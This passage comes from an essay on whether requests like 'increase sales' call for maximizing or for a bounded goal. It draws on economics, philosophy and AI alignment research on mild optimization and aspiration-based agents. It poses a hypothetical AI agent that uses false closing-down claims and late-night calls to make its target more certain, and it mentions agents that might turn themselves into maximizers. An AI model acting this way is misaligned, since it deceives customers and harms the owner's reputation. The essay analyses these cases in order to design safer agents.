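The two companies behave differently along the way. Once the first has its 1,050 users, it has no reason to send junk mail to win another 30. Each new target is also a chance to reconsider. The jam shop's owner might ask for 2 percent more every month until March, find the kitchen full, and not ask again. Both differences largely disappear if an agent automatically sets each new target for itself at the highest rate it thinks it can reach. So it matters a great deal who sets the next target and whether that person considers stopping.

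### As much money as possible

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for pursuing profit in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). The full headline was "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits", a wording that, according to Elrick and Thies, appears nowhere else in his writings. In the article, Friedman writes that owners will generally want "to make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. "Increase" in the headline should therefore be read as maximizing, but readers could learn this only from the article.

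Friedman argues that an executive works for the company's owners and has to run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible. He concludes that an executive who cuts pollution further than the law or the company's interests require is spending the owners' money on something they didn't ask for.

The second step is a claim about what owners want, and Friedman recognizes exceptions. If people set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, its manager should aim to provide those services. Friedman also doesn't object to a proprietor giving up profit for a social purpose, because she is spending her own money. By his standard, if the jam shop's owner prefers free evenings to another $1,000 a month, an assistant who pursues the money anyway is failing her.

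The claim that people want growth without a stated end is more plausible for a large company. One shareholder is saving for retirement, another is paying rent, and a third already has more money than she can spend. The managers can't run the company to suit all those plans, but they don't need to, because each shareholder can use the money for whatever she likes and give away what she doesn't want. So the managers can keep trying to make more money even if each shareholder has enough.

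Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues that purposeful behaviour requires a single objective because it is logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension. For a company, he says, that objective should be its total market value. In the jam shop, selling the most jars, earning the most revenue and making the most profit each require a different price, so an assistant who had to maximize all three couldn't choose a price.

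But the owner can set several minimums, much like Simon's sets of requirements. If she wants to sell at least 900 jars and make at least $3,100 in profit, a price of $6.50 meets both minimums, with 900 jars sold and $3,150 in profit. Jensen could reply that she still needs a way to choose if several prices meet both minimums, or none does. Selten's rules for adjusting aspirations provide a way to choose without a single objective.

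Jensen also argues that society is best off when every firm maximizes its market value, but only if there are no monopolies or externalities (effects on people outside the transaction). When a company's growth harms other people, his argument doesn't show that more growth is better for everyone.

### What executives say and do

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Lanzillotti asked executives at 20 large American companies how they set prices. Their most common aim was a target return on investment. General Motors, for example, aimed for 20 percent after tax. Such a target looks more like an aspiration level than a maximum, although a company might choose 20 percent because it expects a higher price to attract competitors or regulators.

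In 2005 John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of about 400 financial executives. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55 percent would delay a new project even if that sacrificed some value. Managers who were maximizing the company's long-run value wouldn't do that. But many said that hitting the target helped to maintain the share price, so they may have been aiming for a specific earnings number as a way to get the highest share price possible.

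Public statements are weaker evidence. In 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement promising to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies whether their boards had approved it. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said no. Companies would normally ask their boards to approve such a large change of purpose, so the executives probably didn't think they were making one.

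### "We connect people. Period."

In June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice president, posted an internal memo called "The Ugly". The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) reprints it in full. Bosworth wrote that connecting more people might lead to someone's death by exposing them to bullies, or help terrorists coordinate an attack, and that Facebook connects people anyway. He called anything that connects more people more often "*de facto* good" and concluded that "all the work we do in growth is justified", including "questionable" ways of importing people's contacts.

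Bosworth's memo set no limit on growth or on the methods used to achieve it, because he held that more connection is always better and that growth justifies the methods. He denied that the company was doing this for its share price. He treated connecting people as the final aim, with no broader goal by which Facebook could decide when to stop, and thought this was perhaps the only area where the numbers "tell the true story".

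After the memo leaked in 2018, Bosworth said that he hadn't agreed with it even when he wrote it, and had wanted to provoke debate. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that he and most people at Facebook had disagreed strongly with it, and that connecting people "isn't enough by itself". Both men had obvious reasons to distance themselves from the memo. But a former employee described it as one of Bosworth's least popular posts, so it is poor evidence of what most people at Facebook wanted. It does show that someone can state the maximizing position clearly, and that colleagues found this shocking.

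A court later considered how far the company acted on such a view. Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) reports testimony by Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Bejar said that Zuckerberg fostered a culture that put growth and engagement ahead of child safety. Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that Meta employed hundreds of people to work on safety and that he hadn't worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period there.

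The trial ended before anyone ruled on this. A week later, 52 attorneys general reached a settlement with Meta, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Lecher (2026), in *Meta to pay $17 billion*, reports that the company will limit "likes" for teenagers and the time they spend on its platforms. The settlement thus imposes an outside limit on how much teenage attention Meta can get, however much it wanted.

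### The dispute over harmful targets

Definite targets can do harm too. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer, Adam Galinsky and Max Bazerman argued that managers set specific, difficult goals too freely. In one of their examples, the retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a target of $147 in sales per hour, and staff overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. They also cited an experiment in which students made words from letters and reported their own scores. Students with a specific goal were more likely to overstate their scores than students told to do their best, especially when they had narrowly missed the goal.

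Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed the theory that specific, difficult goals improve performance, replied the same year. They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and neglecting hundreds of studies that found benefits. They argued that the scandals came from badly chosen goals and dishonest people, and that researchers already knew about the pitfalls. The critics answered that the side effects were real and that managers needed to hear about them.

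Neither side denies that a bad target can do damage, and they disagree mainly about how often this happens. The $147 an hour goal matters for the jam shop because it is bounded. An assistant with a firm target of 1,200 jars, stuck at 1,190 on the last day of the month, has a reason to cheat that an assistant with a vaguer instruction lacks. So a bounded goal protects customers only if the assistant can reach it honestly or can admit to missing it.

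People don't usually treat "do your best" as an instruction to maximize, though it sounds like one. In 1975 Latham and James Baldes studied American logging drivers who had been loading their trucks to only about 60 percent of the legal weight. When managers replaced "do your best" with a goal of 94 percent, the loads rose to about 90 percent. The drivers had evidently not been doing their best. Their employer would have liked heavier loads all along, so they were wrong to settle for lighter ones.

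### When people want the best available

Someone who asks an app for the cheapest flight to Lisbon wants the cheapest, not the third cheapest. The airlines have already set the prices, and the app can compare them all in a second. But if the cheapest flight saves $4 and adds a nine-hour wait in Frankfurt, most travellers would rather hear about the next cheapest.

At an auction, the seller wants the highest bid, and the auctioneer stops when nobody will go higher. Many sellers also set a reserve price, below which they won't sell, but they want a higher bid just as much after the bidding passes it.

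In a contest, as in an election, people try to do as well as possible because they don't know how well their rivals will do. For example, a baker who enters a jam competition can't taste the other jams first to find out how good a jam must be to win.

Some safety goals are set at the end of a scale. In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the aim that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. But Sweden didn't limit cars to walking pace, though that would save a lot of lives. British workplace law makes a similar compromise explicit. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which courts interpret as continuing until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This standard requires far more than a comfortable level of safety, but less than the maximum possible.

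### Doing the most good

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to help others, has one of the most openly maximizing aims. Michael Nielsen quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of its founders, who describes the aim as working out how to "benefit others as much as possible" and then acting on it. Nielsen adds that many members advocate backing away from maximizing.

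In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run a large funder of effective altruism, calls doing the most good possible a powerful idea and is happy to count himself an effective altruist. But he thinks that maximizing anything means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are very sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists can't reliably define or measure "good", and they disagree about it profoundly. Some think a future with more people is better, others think nearly the opposite, and the two groups would be enemies if both maximized without restraint.

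He also worries that someone who cares only about the total amount of good might exaggerate to get people to donate, or break a promise when a better use of the time came along. He doubts that any formula could replace the many rules of thumb that make people good friends and trustworthy colleagues.

Karnofsky thinks honesty is good in itself, and he mostly agrees that lying and breaking promises do more harm than good in the end, which would lead a *correct* maximizer to avoid them. But he doesn't expect everyone to be convinced. Even if 80 percent of the movement's utilitarians (people who judge actions by their total effect on well-being) concluded that honesty was best, the other 20 percent could make the movement unusually dishonest and might tempt the rest to follow. So promoting a worthwhile goal as something to maximize can still harm that goal.

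Karnofsky observed that most effective altruists sound more like maximizers in their writing than they are in practice. They choose a job that does a lot of good, give an unusual amount to charity, and otherwise live much as they would have anyway. One commenter thought he had the danger backwards, since people's wish to be liked and to live a normal life already pushes them towards moderation, and they need reminding why maximizing matters. Two months later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most prominent donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. After the collapse, Karnofsky said he would be less reassuring about how well the movement avoided the dangers of maximizing.

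Karnofsky's essay shows that people can sincerely adopt a maximizing aim and still refuse to pursue it without limits. Their restraint doesn't come from having done enough good, since Karnofsky never suggests that some amount would be sufficient. This is another case that fits neither the literal maximizing reading nor the bounded one.

### What sets these cases apart

An agent might use four features to recognize when a person wants as much as possible: explicit wording, a fixed set of options, easy comparison, and a named quantity close to what the person ultimately wants.

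| Request | Wording asks for the most | Fixed set of options | Cheap to compare | Close to the final aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest flight to Lisbon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly |
| A good price at auction | No, but understood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The most good possible | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Profit for a large company's shareholders | Sometimes | No | No | Fairly |
| "Increase sales" at the jam shop | No | No | No | No |

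The wording is the least reliable of the four signs. Auctioneers try to get the highest price without being told to, and effective altruists say "as much as possible" but then hold back. Closeness to the final aim better explains why someone would keep wanting more of a quantity, since no broader goal would suffer. In the flight search, the quantity only roughly matches the traveller's final aim, so the wait in Frankfurt matters.

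A fixed set of options also limits the damage that maximizing can do. The app can only choose from a list of flights, so the worst it can do is pick a bad one. Someone trying to do the most good, or make the most profit, can invent methods that nobody has checked, including fraud.

An AI agent that can compare a thousand ways of selling jam in an afternoon would change one answer in the last row, because comparing them would take little effort. The owner would still want the sales as a means to something else, and the agent could still find a method nobody had listed.

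## Is a bounded goal just maximization under another description?

An owner who wants sales only as a means to something else may want as much of that as she can get. If she stops at 1,200 jars because she would rather have her evenings free, she has done what is best for her overall, and "1,200 is enough" is just a short way of saying so. The philosopher Michael Slote notes that many economists and philosophers think settling for less than the best makes sense only as part of a larger effort to get the best.

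### When to stop looking

Someone who wants the best overall result, like the ideal searcher in the experiment with sums, stops looking once the expected gain from more looking is no longer worth the effort. Suppose the assistant has found a café that will take 200 jars this month. Another week of looking has a 10 percent chance of finding one that would take 300, and the extra 100 jars would earn $300. The extra week is therefore worth $30 on average. If it costs $50 of the assistant's time, the assistant should accept the first café.

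A satisficer who wanted 200 jars would have stopped at the same café. Schmidtz replies that the two still follow different rules, because they need different information. The optimizer needs to estimate a chance, a gain and a cost, while the satisficer only needs to know whether 200 jars is enough.

Working out the best time to stop can also be more trouble than it is worth. Someone who wanted to try exactly the right number of toothpastes would have to find out how likely the next brand was to be better, and few people care enough about toothpaste to do that.

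The two rules lead to different decisions when the cost of searching changes. If an AI agent can do the week's search for $1, the optimizer should keep looking, but the satisficer still stops because the 200 jars are already in hand.

In *We Are Optimizers*, Goh thinks that replies like Schmidtz's define optimizing too narrowly. People can decide roughly how long to look and what to consider, then choose the best of what they find. The preliminary decisions only need to be good enough, because someone who spent a lifetime perfecting them would never make the final one. This broader definition makes optimizing much easier, but it also makes the label less informative, since it covers even an assistant who picks the best of three cafés on the way to work.

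Deciding how to decide has no obvious stopping point, which is a reason to let the preliminary decisions be rough. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes someone deciding how much to save for retirement, who could first choose a method for deciding, and before that, a method for choosing methods. Each extra stage might improve the result, but it also takes thought.

Thorstad proposes judging a way of deciding separately from the decisions it produces. Suppose someone books the first hotel room she finds that costs under $150, has three stars and breakfast, and is within five miles of a conference. She may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up in a barely acceptable one for $149. Her method could still be sensible, even though this booking was a mistake. Similarly, an assistant who always stops at 1,200 jars will sometimes miss a worthwhile sale,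 but that doesn't prove the assistant should have used another rule.

### Five offers for a house

The time and effort of searching can't explain why someone would turn down a better option that is already available. Goh imagines a seller, Moe, who has five offers for a house, each 20 percent higher than the last. Moe knows about all of them, every buyer will keep their word, there is no delay, and Moe cares only about the price. If the lowest offer is $100,000, the fourth is $172,800 and the fifth is $207,360. Could Moe have a good reason to take the fourth?

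Goh thinks not. Moe presumably prefers the fourth offer to the third because it is higher, and the fifth is higher still. Moe could say that the fourth buyer is a friend, or that it is good to be modest, but that introduces something other than price. Friendship justifies taking the fourth offer only if it is worth more to Moe than the $34,560 difference, and in that case the fourth offer is the best one after all. The same applies to any other reason strong enough to justify the lower offer.

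Goh treats a real holiday in the same way. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan was on the Italian Riviera when somebody offered her a trip to Rome. She thought she would be happier there but was content to stay. Goh supposes that she had seven days left, each worth 10 points on the Riviera or 12 in Rome, and that the journey would take a day and cost 2 points in hassle:

Riviera: 7 × 10 = 70

Rome: 6 × 12 − 2 = 70

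With these numbers, staying is as good as going. One more point of hassle would make staying the best choice, and one less would make it second best, though Greenspan's thinking could be the same in all three cases. Goh concludes that whether someone is optimizing depends on how they decide, which other people can't see. That makes it equally hard to prove that Greenspan was satisficing and that she wasn't.

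The philosopher Michael Byron raised a more general objection in the 1990s. On a common view, being rational just means finding good means to the ends you already have. Byron argued that people who hold this view can't consistently say that it is sometimes rational to choose a merely satisfactory means. If one means serves your end better than another, the theory gives no reason to choose the worse one.

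This argument depends on what the end is. If the owner wants as much money as possible, selling 1,200 jars serves her end less well than selling 1,400. If she wants at least $3,600 a month, selling 1,200 jars fully achieves her end, and selling 1,400 wouldn't achieve it any better. Schmidtz calls people who want only a limited amount *moderate*. The bounded reading requires owners to be moderate about sales but not to satisfice, so it could be true even if Goh and Byron are right.

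### In defence of moderation

Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, defends the stronger claim that people can rationally turn down something better. His first example is an office worker who has had a good lunch and sits beside a fridge full of free snacks. The worker would enjoy a snack but doesn't take one because they are fine without it, not because they are on a diet or afraid of spoiling dinner.

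Going without a snack may be too trivial to count as a real loss, so Slote adds a fairy tale. A hero with one wish asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He knows that he could have asked for more and would have been better off with it, but readers don't think he is a fool.

Philip Pettit objected that the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth, because it is good, but no reason to choose it *over* great wealth. One of Slote's two replies is that people don't always need such a reason. He recalls a story that the politician Arthur Balfour spent 20 minutes trying to find a reason to prefer one of two staircases leading to a party, when he could sensibly have taken either. The example doesn't help the hero much, because the staircases were equally good and the two fortunes aren't.

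Slote also replies that "it's much more than I need" is a reason in itself, though not for someone who always wants the most. Goh answers that if people's attitudes decide what counts as a reason for them, any choice becomes rational. Someone going blind from overwork could defend working even harder by saying that only the greatest possible fortune will do.

Slote argues that the hero can prefer to have no more than he needs, and get what he prefers, without maximizing anything. If getting what he prefers made him a maximizer, the same reasoning would show that nobody ever makes a sacrifice, since a person who dies to save others also does what they most want to do. Yet we don't conclude that this person was pursuing their own greatest good. Van Roojen, in *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought*, also ties the question to a wider one in ethics, arguing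 that satisficing can be rational if some reasons for acting have nothing to do with maximizing value of any kind.

What someone wants may matter as much as how they choose. Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, finds stopping at a sufficient level very attractive when the good is subjective, as in Slote's snack example, but he warns that a principle can be plausible for one set of values but not for another. An owner can reasonably say she is comfortable enough, while it would be much stranger for a vaccination charity with money left over to say it had saved enough children.

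Slote and Goh disagree less about house sales than they seem to. Slote agrees that a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 may well take the $90,000, partly because nobody can be sure they will never need the extra money. He mainly objects to holding out for more when $80,000 is a good price.

### Can every goal be written as reward?

A more general version of the objection comes from reinforcement learning, where an artificial agent receives rewards as it acts, each a single number. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximizing the expected total of such rewards. If so, "sell about 1,200 jars" must also be a maximization target, even though it isn't worded as one.

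Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, which are sequences of what happens and what the agent does. The ranking also covers lotteries between histories, since an agent can rarely be sure what will happen. They prove that maximizing reward can represent the ranking if, and only if, it meets five conditions:

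1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the owner prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
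5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event at the start of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a number γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on the event.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the first four are enough to give every lottery a numerical value. The fifth is new, and it lets the agent calculate that value one event at a time:

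value of a history = reward for the first event + γ × value of the rest

A bounded goal can meet all five conditions if the agent can see the running total. The designer could give it a reward of 1 when monthly sales reach 1,200 jars and nothing for any jar after that. Suppose instead that the agent sees only each week's sales. The owner is indifferent between selling 1,000 jars over three weeks and selling 500, since both fall short of 1,200. If a week with 200 sales comes before each, the totals become 1,200 and 700, and she is no longer indifferent. That breaks the fifth condition, under which adding the same earlier week multiplies the difference in value by γ, so a difference of zero must stay zero. Adding the running total to what the agent observes solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues suggest a similar repair for goals that penalize unpredictable results.

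Some reasonable-sounding goals break other conditions. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals that maximize one thing while keeping the average of another above a limit. Suppose the owner wants as many sales as possible, provided that she has at least four free evenings a month on average:

| Plan | Jars | Free evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Put up posters | 1,100 | 4 |
| Run a market stall | 1,500 | 2 |
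| Change nothing | 1,000 | 10 |

She prefers the posters to the stall because the stall leaves her too few evenings. But a coin toss between the posters and changing nothing gives an average of 1,050 jars and seven evenings, while a coin toss between the stall and changing nothing gives an average of 1,250 jars and six evenings. Both averages leave her enough evenings, so she prefers the toss with the stall, which gives more jars. This violates independence, so no reward of the required kind can represent her goal. The theorem is compatible with her being irrational and with the conditions being too strict for ordinary goals.

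Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that *some* reward fits the owner's ranking, not that the reward is the number of jars or that she calculates anything. As with Gabriel's degeneracy problem, somebody can always find a function that an agent's action maximized, which would make every agent a maximizer. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) therefore reserves "maximizer" for agents that take a function and search for the action that gives it the highest value.

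### Best for the owner or most jars?

Even if every sensible owner maximizes how well things go for her overall, she isn't maximizing sales. If things go best for her at 1,200 jars, she wants the assistant to aim for about 1,200, and an assistant who gives away 2,200 is making things worse for her overall. Her overall goal would then explain why she has a stopping point for sales, and the bounded reading of "increase sales" requires only that she has one.

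Accepting the objection does make the level less permanent, because the best stopping point changes when selling gets cheaper. For some owners, it could rise above what the shop can produce. But whether it does depends on what the owner values, and nobody could learn that from the theorem.

### A small target and an extreme campaign

So far, the question has been whether an owner with a bounded goal is secretly maximizing. An agent can also take a bounded goal and pursue it without restraint. As an illustration, suppose the owner asks an AI agent for 100 extra jars this month, and the agent finds three campaigns:

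| Campaign | Chance of 100 extra jars | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| A tasting table outside the shop | 90% | A crowded pavement on Saturdays |
| Daily emails to every past customer | 97% | Dozens of annoyed customers |
| Emails, late-night calls and a false claim that the shop is closing | 99.9% | Lasting damage to the shop's reputation |

An agent that maximizes its chance of success chooses the last option. It gets no credit for a 101st jar, but it still gains by making the first 100 more certain. At $3 a jar, raising the chance of success from 90 to 99.9 percent is worth about $30 to the owner. She would never trade her reputation for that, but the agent's goal doesn't include her reputation.

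*Mild optimization*, an article in Arbital's online guide to AI alignment, describes an agent that only has to paint one car pink. The agent ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always makes success slightly more likely, the agent always has a reason to use more.

An agent that maximizes a bounded score may keep working even after it has succeeded. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong considers such an agent making paperclips, which might keep counting them in case it had made a mistake. By contrast, an agent satisfied with an expected total of nine can stop when it is 90 percent sure of having made ten. In the jam shop, the maximizing agent could sell 100 extra jars and then call every customer to check that nobody was planning to return one.

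The owner could instead tell the agent to accept any campaign with at least a 90 percent chance of success. All three campaigns then qualify, so the agent has no reason to prefer the tasting table. As Armstrong's title suggests, an agent that can modify itself might also decide that the easiest way to reach a satisfactory level is to become a maximizer.

The computing power needed for planning may hold an agent back a little. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* observes that an agent that wants to save computing power should search less hard for the perfect plan. But thinking of a false closing-down notice doesn't take much computing power.

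### Agents that aim for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) presents an algorithm for agents that don't maximize the quantities in their instructions. The user chooses some quantities to track and specifies an *aspiration set*, which contains every acceptable combination of average results. In one example, the task is to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent never has to convert fruit and money into a single score. The jam shop's owner could likewise ask for 1,150 to 1,250 jars, at most $300 of advertising and at most 45 hours of her time.

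Aiming for an average isn't safe in itself, because an agent can hit an average by mixing extremes. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024), an article from the same project, gives the example of an agent that has to return the global temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average temperature is right. The researchers therefore wanted a method that lets the agent take moderate actions and adjust its target as it goes.

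The article explains the method with a household robot that goes shopping for apples. The robot can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time only two-thirds of the time, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. It starts by working out the lowest and highest average number of apples it could get after each action:

| Action | Lowest average | Highest average |
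|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the household wants 2.5 apples on average. The robot can take the bus because the bus's range, 2 to 4, includes 2.5. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the robot's new target when it reaches the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It can meet this target by buying one pack with 75 percent probability and two packs with 25 percent probability. If the bus is late, the robot goes home with nothing. The overall average is ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5.

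The robot passes its target from step to step in this way, rescaling it to fit what is still possible. The article proves that the average matches the original target as long as that target was achievable and the robot's model of the world is correct. The robot could also have walked to the market five times out of six, bought three apples each time, and otherwise stayed at home. This also averages 2.5 apples, so the household's instruction allows either plan.

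With several quantities, each range becomes a multidimensional shape, and the agent shifts and shrinks the aspiration set to fit inside each action's shape. It chooses one action freely, then picks others that would move the average back in different directions. It randomizes among them, giving the freely chosen action the highest probability that keeps the average acceptable.

Dima and colleagues use this freedom for safety. In their design, the agent tries to avoid situations with high *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable it could make the future if it broke down or wanted to cause chaos. A second criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default, such as how people do the same job. A third favours plans whose results vary less. The researchers advise against maximizing even these criteria. They suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more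 likely, because a random acceptable action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

The jam shop's owner could ask for at least a 90 percent chance of 100 extra jars and at most a 1 percent chance of a formal complaint. These limits would exclude the false closing-down notice if the agent could predict the complaints. If she hadn't thought of complaints, the default-behaviour criterion might still count against ringing customers late at night, since shop assistants rarely do that.

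An agent that must sell *at least* 1,200 jars is free to sell as many as possible. Dima and colleagues' agent may also start with a minimum, but it shrinks its aspirations from step to step and can end up with a range that stops short of the maximum.

The guarantee covers averages, so selling no extra jars half the time and 200 the other half counts as selling 100. The errors mostly cancel out for a household that buys apples every week, but not for an owner whose rent is due on the first. She would have to specify a probability or ask for steadier results. The algorithm also needs a finite model of the world with known probabilities, in which the same situation never comes up twice, and a shop is much messier than that. The safety criteria are rules of thumb, so an agent could meet its aspiration exactly, score well on all of them and still do harm that none of them measures.

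### Research since 2024

Dima and colleagues, who issued a slightly corrected version of their paper in February 2025, report early experiments suggesting that, at least with a single quantity, an agent could learn the ranges by trial and error instead of calculating them from a complete model. SatisfIA, the project behind the algorithm, is based at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and is looking for funding, according to its undated website.

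Other researchers have further developed the rule that sent the jam shop's assistant from cafés to gift shops. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) applies it to choices where the best option depends on the circumstances, for example if cafés bought more jam in summer and gift shops bought more at Christmas. Researchers usually judge such agents by *regret*, the gap between what the agent got and what the best option would have given it, but the agent can't observe that gap while it is learning. The paper instead uses *subjective regret*, the total shortfall of results from the aspiration level, which the agent can calculate. In November 2026, Shinriki and colleagues tested their version of the rule against another satisficing method and Thompson sampling, a leading method for maximizing reward.

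These rules are based on how often each method succeeds, so an agent using one to choose between the tasting table and the false closing-down notice would still need another way to account for the shop's reputation.

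## How can a listener work out how much is enough?

Researchers who build satisficing agents give them a target, such as 2.5 apples. The jam shop's assistant gets only the words "increase sales" and has to estimate the target from what it knows about the owner. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, so the assistant also has to consider which mistakes would do the most harm and when to ask the owner.

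### Clues around the request

Suppose the assistant looks around the shop before deciding what the owner meant.

| Clue | In the jam shop | What the assistant can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Past results | Sales have stayed between 950 and 1,050 jars for a year | The owner might not notice a rise to 1,040, and has never seen 2,000 |
| Budget | She offers $300 for advertising | At $3 a jar, she needs at least 100 extra jars to get the money back |
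| Deadline | She wants results by the end of next month | She probably isn't thinking of a second kitchen |
| The speaker's role | The request comes from a weekend manager, not the owner | The manager can't hire a cook, so the level is probably within the kitchen's 1,300 jars |
| What the money is for | The rent is going up by $600 a month | Another 200 jars a month would cover it |
| Who else is affected | The cook would have to work longer hours to make more than 1,300 jars | Going past 1,300 needs the cook's agreement too |
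| Similar requests | Last spring the assistant raised sales by 8 percent, and the owner was delighted | A similar rise might be enough again |

If the money has a particular purpose, that is the most useful clue, because a listener can use it to work out a figure and to tell when that figure should change, such as when cheaper glass makes each jar more profitable. The budget is a weaker guide to the amount. It sets a rough minimum, since nobody plans to spend $300 to earn $90, but an owner with $300 to spend might be hoping for 100 extra jars or for 500.

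The owner's delight last spring is only a rough guide to how much would be enough now. A rise of 8 percent was enough then, but she might have been happier still with 20 percent, and success tends to raise people's aspiration levels.

### Combining the clues with the words

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how the assistant can combine the clues with the owner's words:

P(level | words, context) ∝ P(words | level, context) × P(level | context)

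The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, called the *prior*, is how likely the assistant considers each level before hearing the request. The term before it is how likely an owner with that level in mind would be to choose those words. Multiplying the two gives a score for each level, and dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives that level's probability.

In an illustration with made-up numbers, the assistant considers three levels and estimates how likely an owner who wanted each one would be to say only "increase sales".

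| Level the owner wants | Prior | Chance of saying just "increase sales" | Score | Probability after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5% (1,050 jars) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| +20% (1,200 jars) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| +100% (2,000 jars) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An owner who wanted to double her sales would almost certainly mention it. Since she didn't, the probability that she wants this falls from 10 percent to 2 percent. But her words hardly help the assistant choose between 1,050 jars and 1,200, because owners who want either would say much the same thing.

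The assistant learns more from a letter on the counter about the rent increase. Suppose the chance that the owner would leave such a letter there is 10 percent if she wants 5 percent more sales, 60 percent if she wants 20 percent more, and 20 percent if she wants to double her sales. Multiplying the scores by these chances gives 0.03, 0.12 and 0.002. The probability that she wants 20 percent more, or about 1,200 jars, is now 79 percent.

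The assistant should not count the same clue twice. If the owner also grumbles about the rent, that adds very little to the letter, because both come from the same rent increase. Treating the grumbling as new evidence of equal strength would wrongly raise the probability of 1,200 jars to about 95 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the owner has one of these three levels in mind. The assistant could instead start from the original figures, allow a 20 percent chance that she wants growth without any sufficient level, and scale down the other three priors to make room. If such an owner would say just "increase sales" 60 percent of the time, then after hearing the request the assistant should put the chance that she has no level in mind at about 23 percent. So this method can't establish the bounded reading, because an assistant who considers only bounded goals will always conclude that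 the owner has one.

### How big is "big"?

If the owner asks for "a big increase", she still hasn't given a number. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman's *Adjectival vagueness in a Bayesian model of interpretation* (2017) explains how listeners understand such words. It uses a *rational speech act* model, in which the listener works out why a speaker would choose these words, and the speaker chooses them with a listener in mind. The listener estimates how large an increase the speaker means and, at the same time, how large an increase must be to count as "big".

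A simplified version can use the same three levels and priors. Suppose "big" might mean at least 5, 20 or 100 percent, and the assistant considers these thresholds equally likely. The owner can say "a big increase" or just "an increase". The second phrase leaves the assistant's priors unchanged. She chooses each phrase with a probability proportional to how likely it is to lead the assistant to the level she wants.

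If she wants 20 percent and the threshold is 20 percent, "big" rules out the smallest level. The assistant would then give her level a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.4 if she left the word out, so she says "big" two-thirds of the time. If the threshold is 5 percent, "big" rules out nothing, and she says it half the time. If the threshold is 100 percent, she can't truthfully say it.

| Level she wants | Chance of saying "big" if it means at least 5% | If it means at least 20% | If it means at least 100% |
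|---|---|---|---|
| +5% | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| +20% | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| +100% | 1/2 | 2/3 | 10/11 |

Adding up each row and multiplying by the prior gives probabilities of about 27 percent for the smallest level, 50 percent for the middle one and 22 percent for the largest. The listener's best guess is now 1,200 jars, although neither person has defined "big". The listener settles on a threshold in between because "big" would be pointless if the threshold were very low and rarely true if it were very high. In a business where sales often double, the same word would suggest a larger rise.

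The model shows how an owner can convey a rough level without having worked out a number. It is less useful for plain "increase", which is true of any rise.

### Requests made with ordinary cases in mind

An owner who says "increase sales" is probably thinking of posters, discounts and cafés. For a similar problem, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues, proposes that an artificial agent should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had considered.

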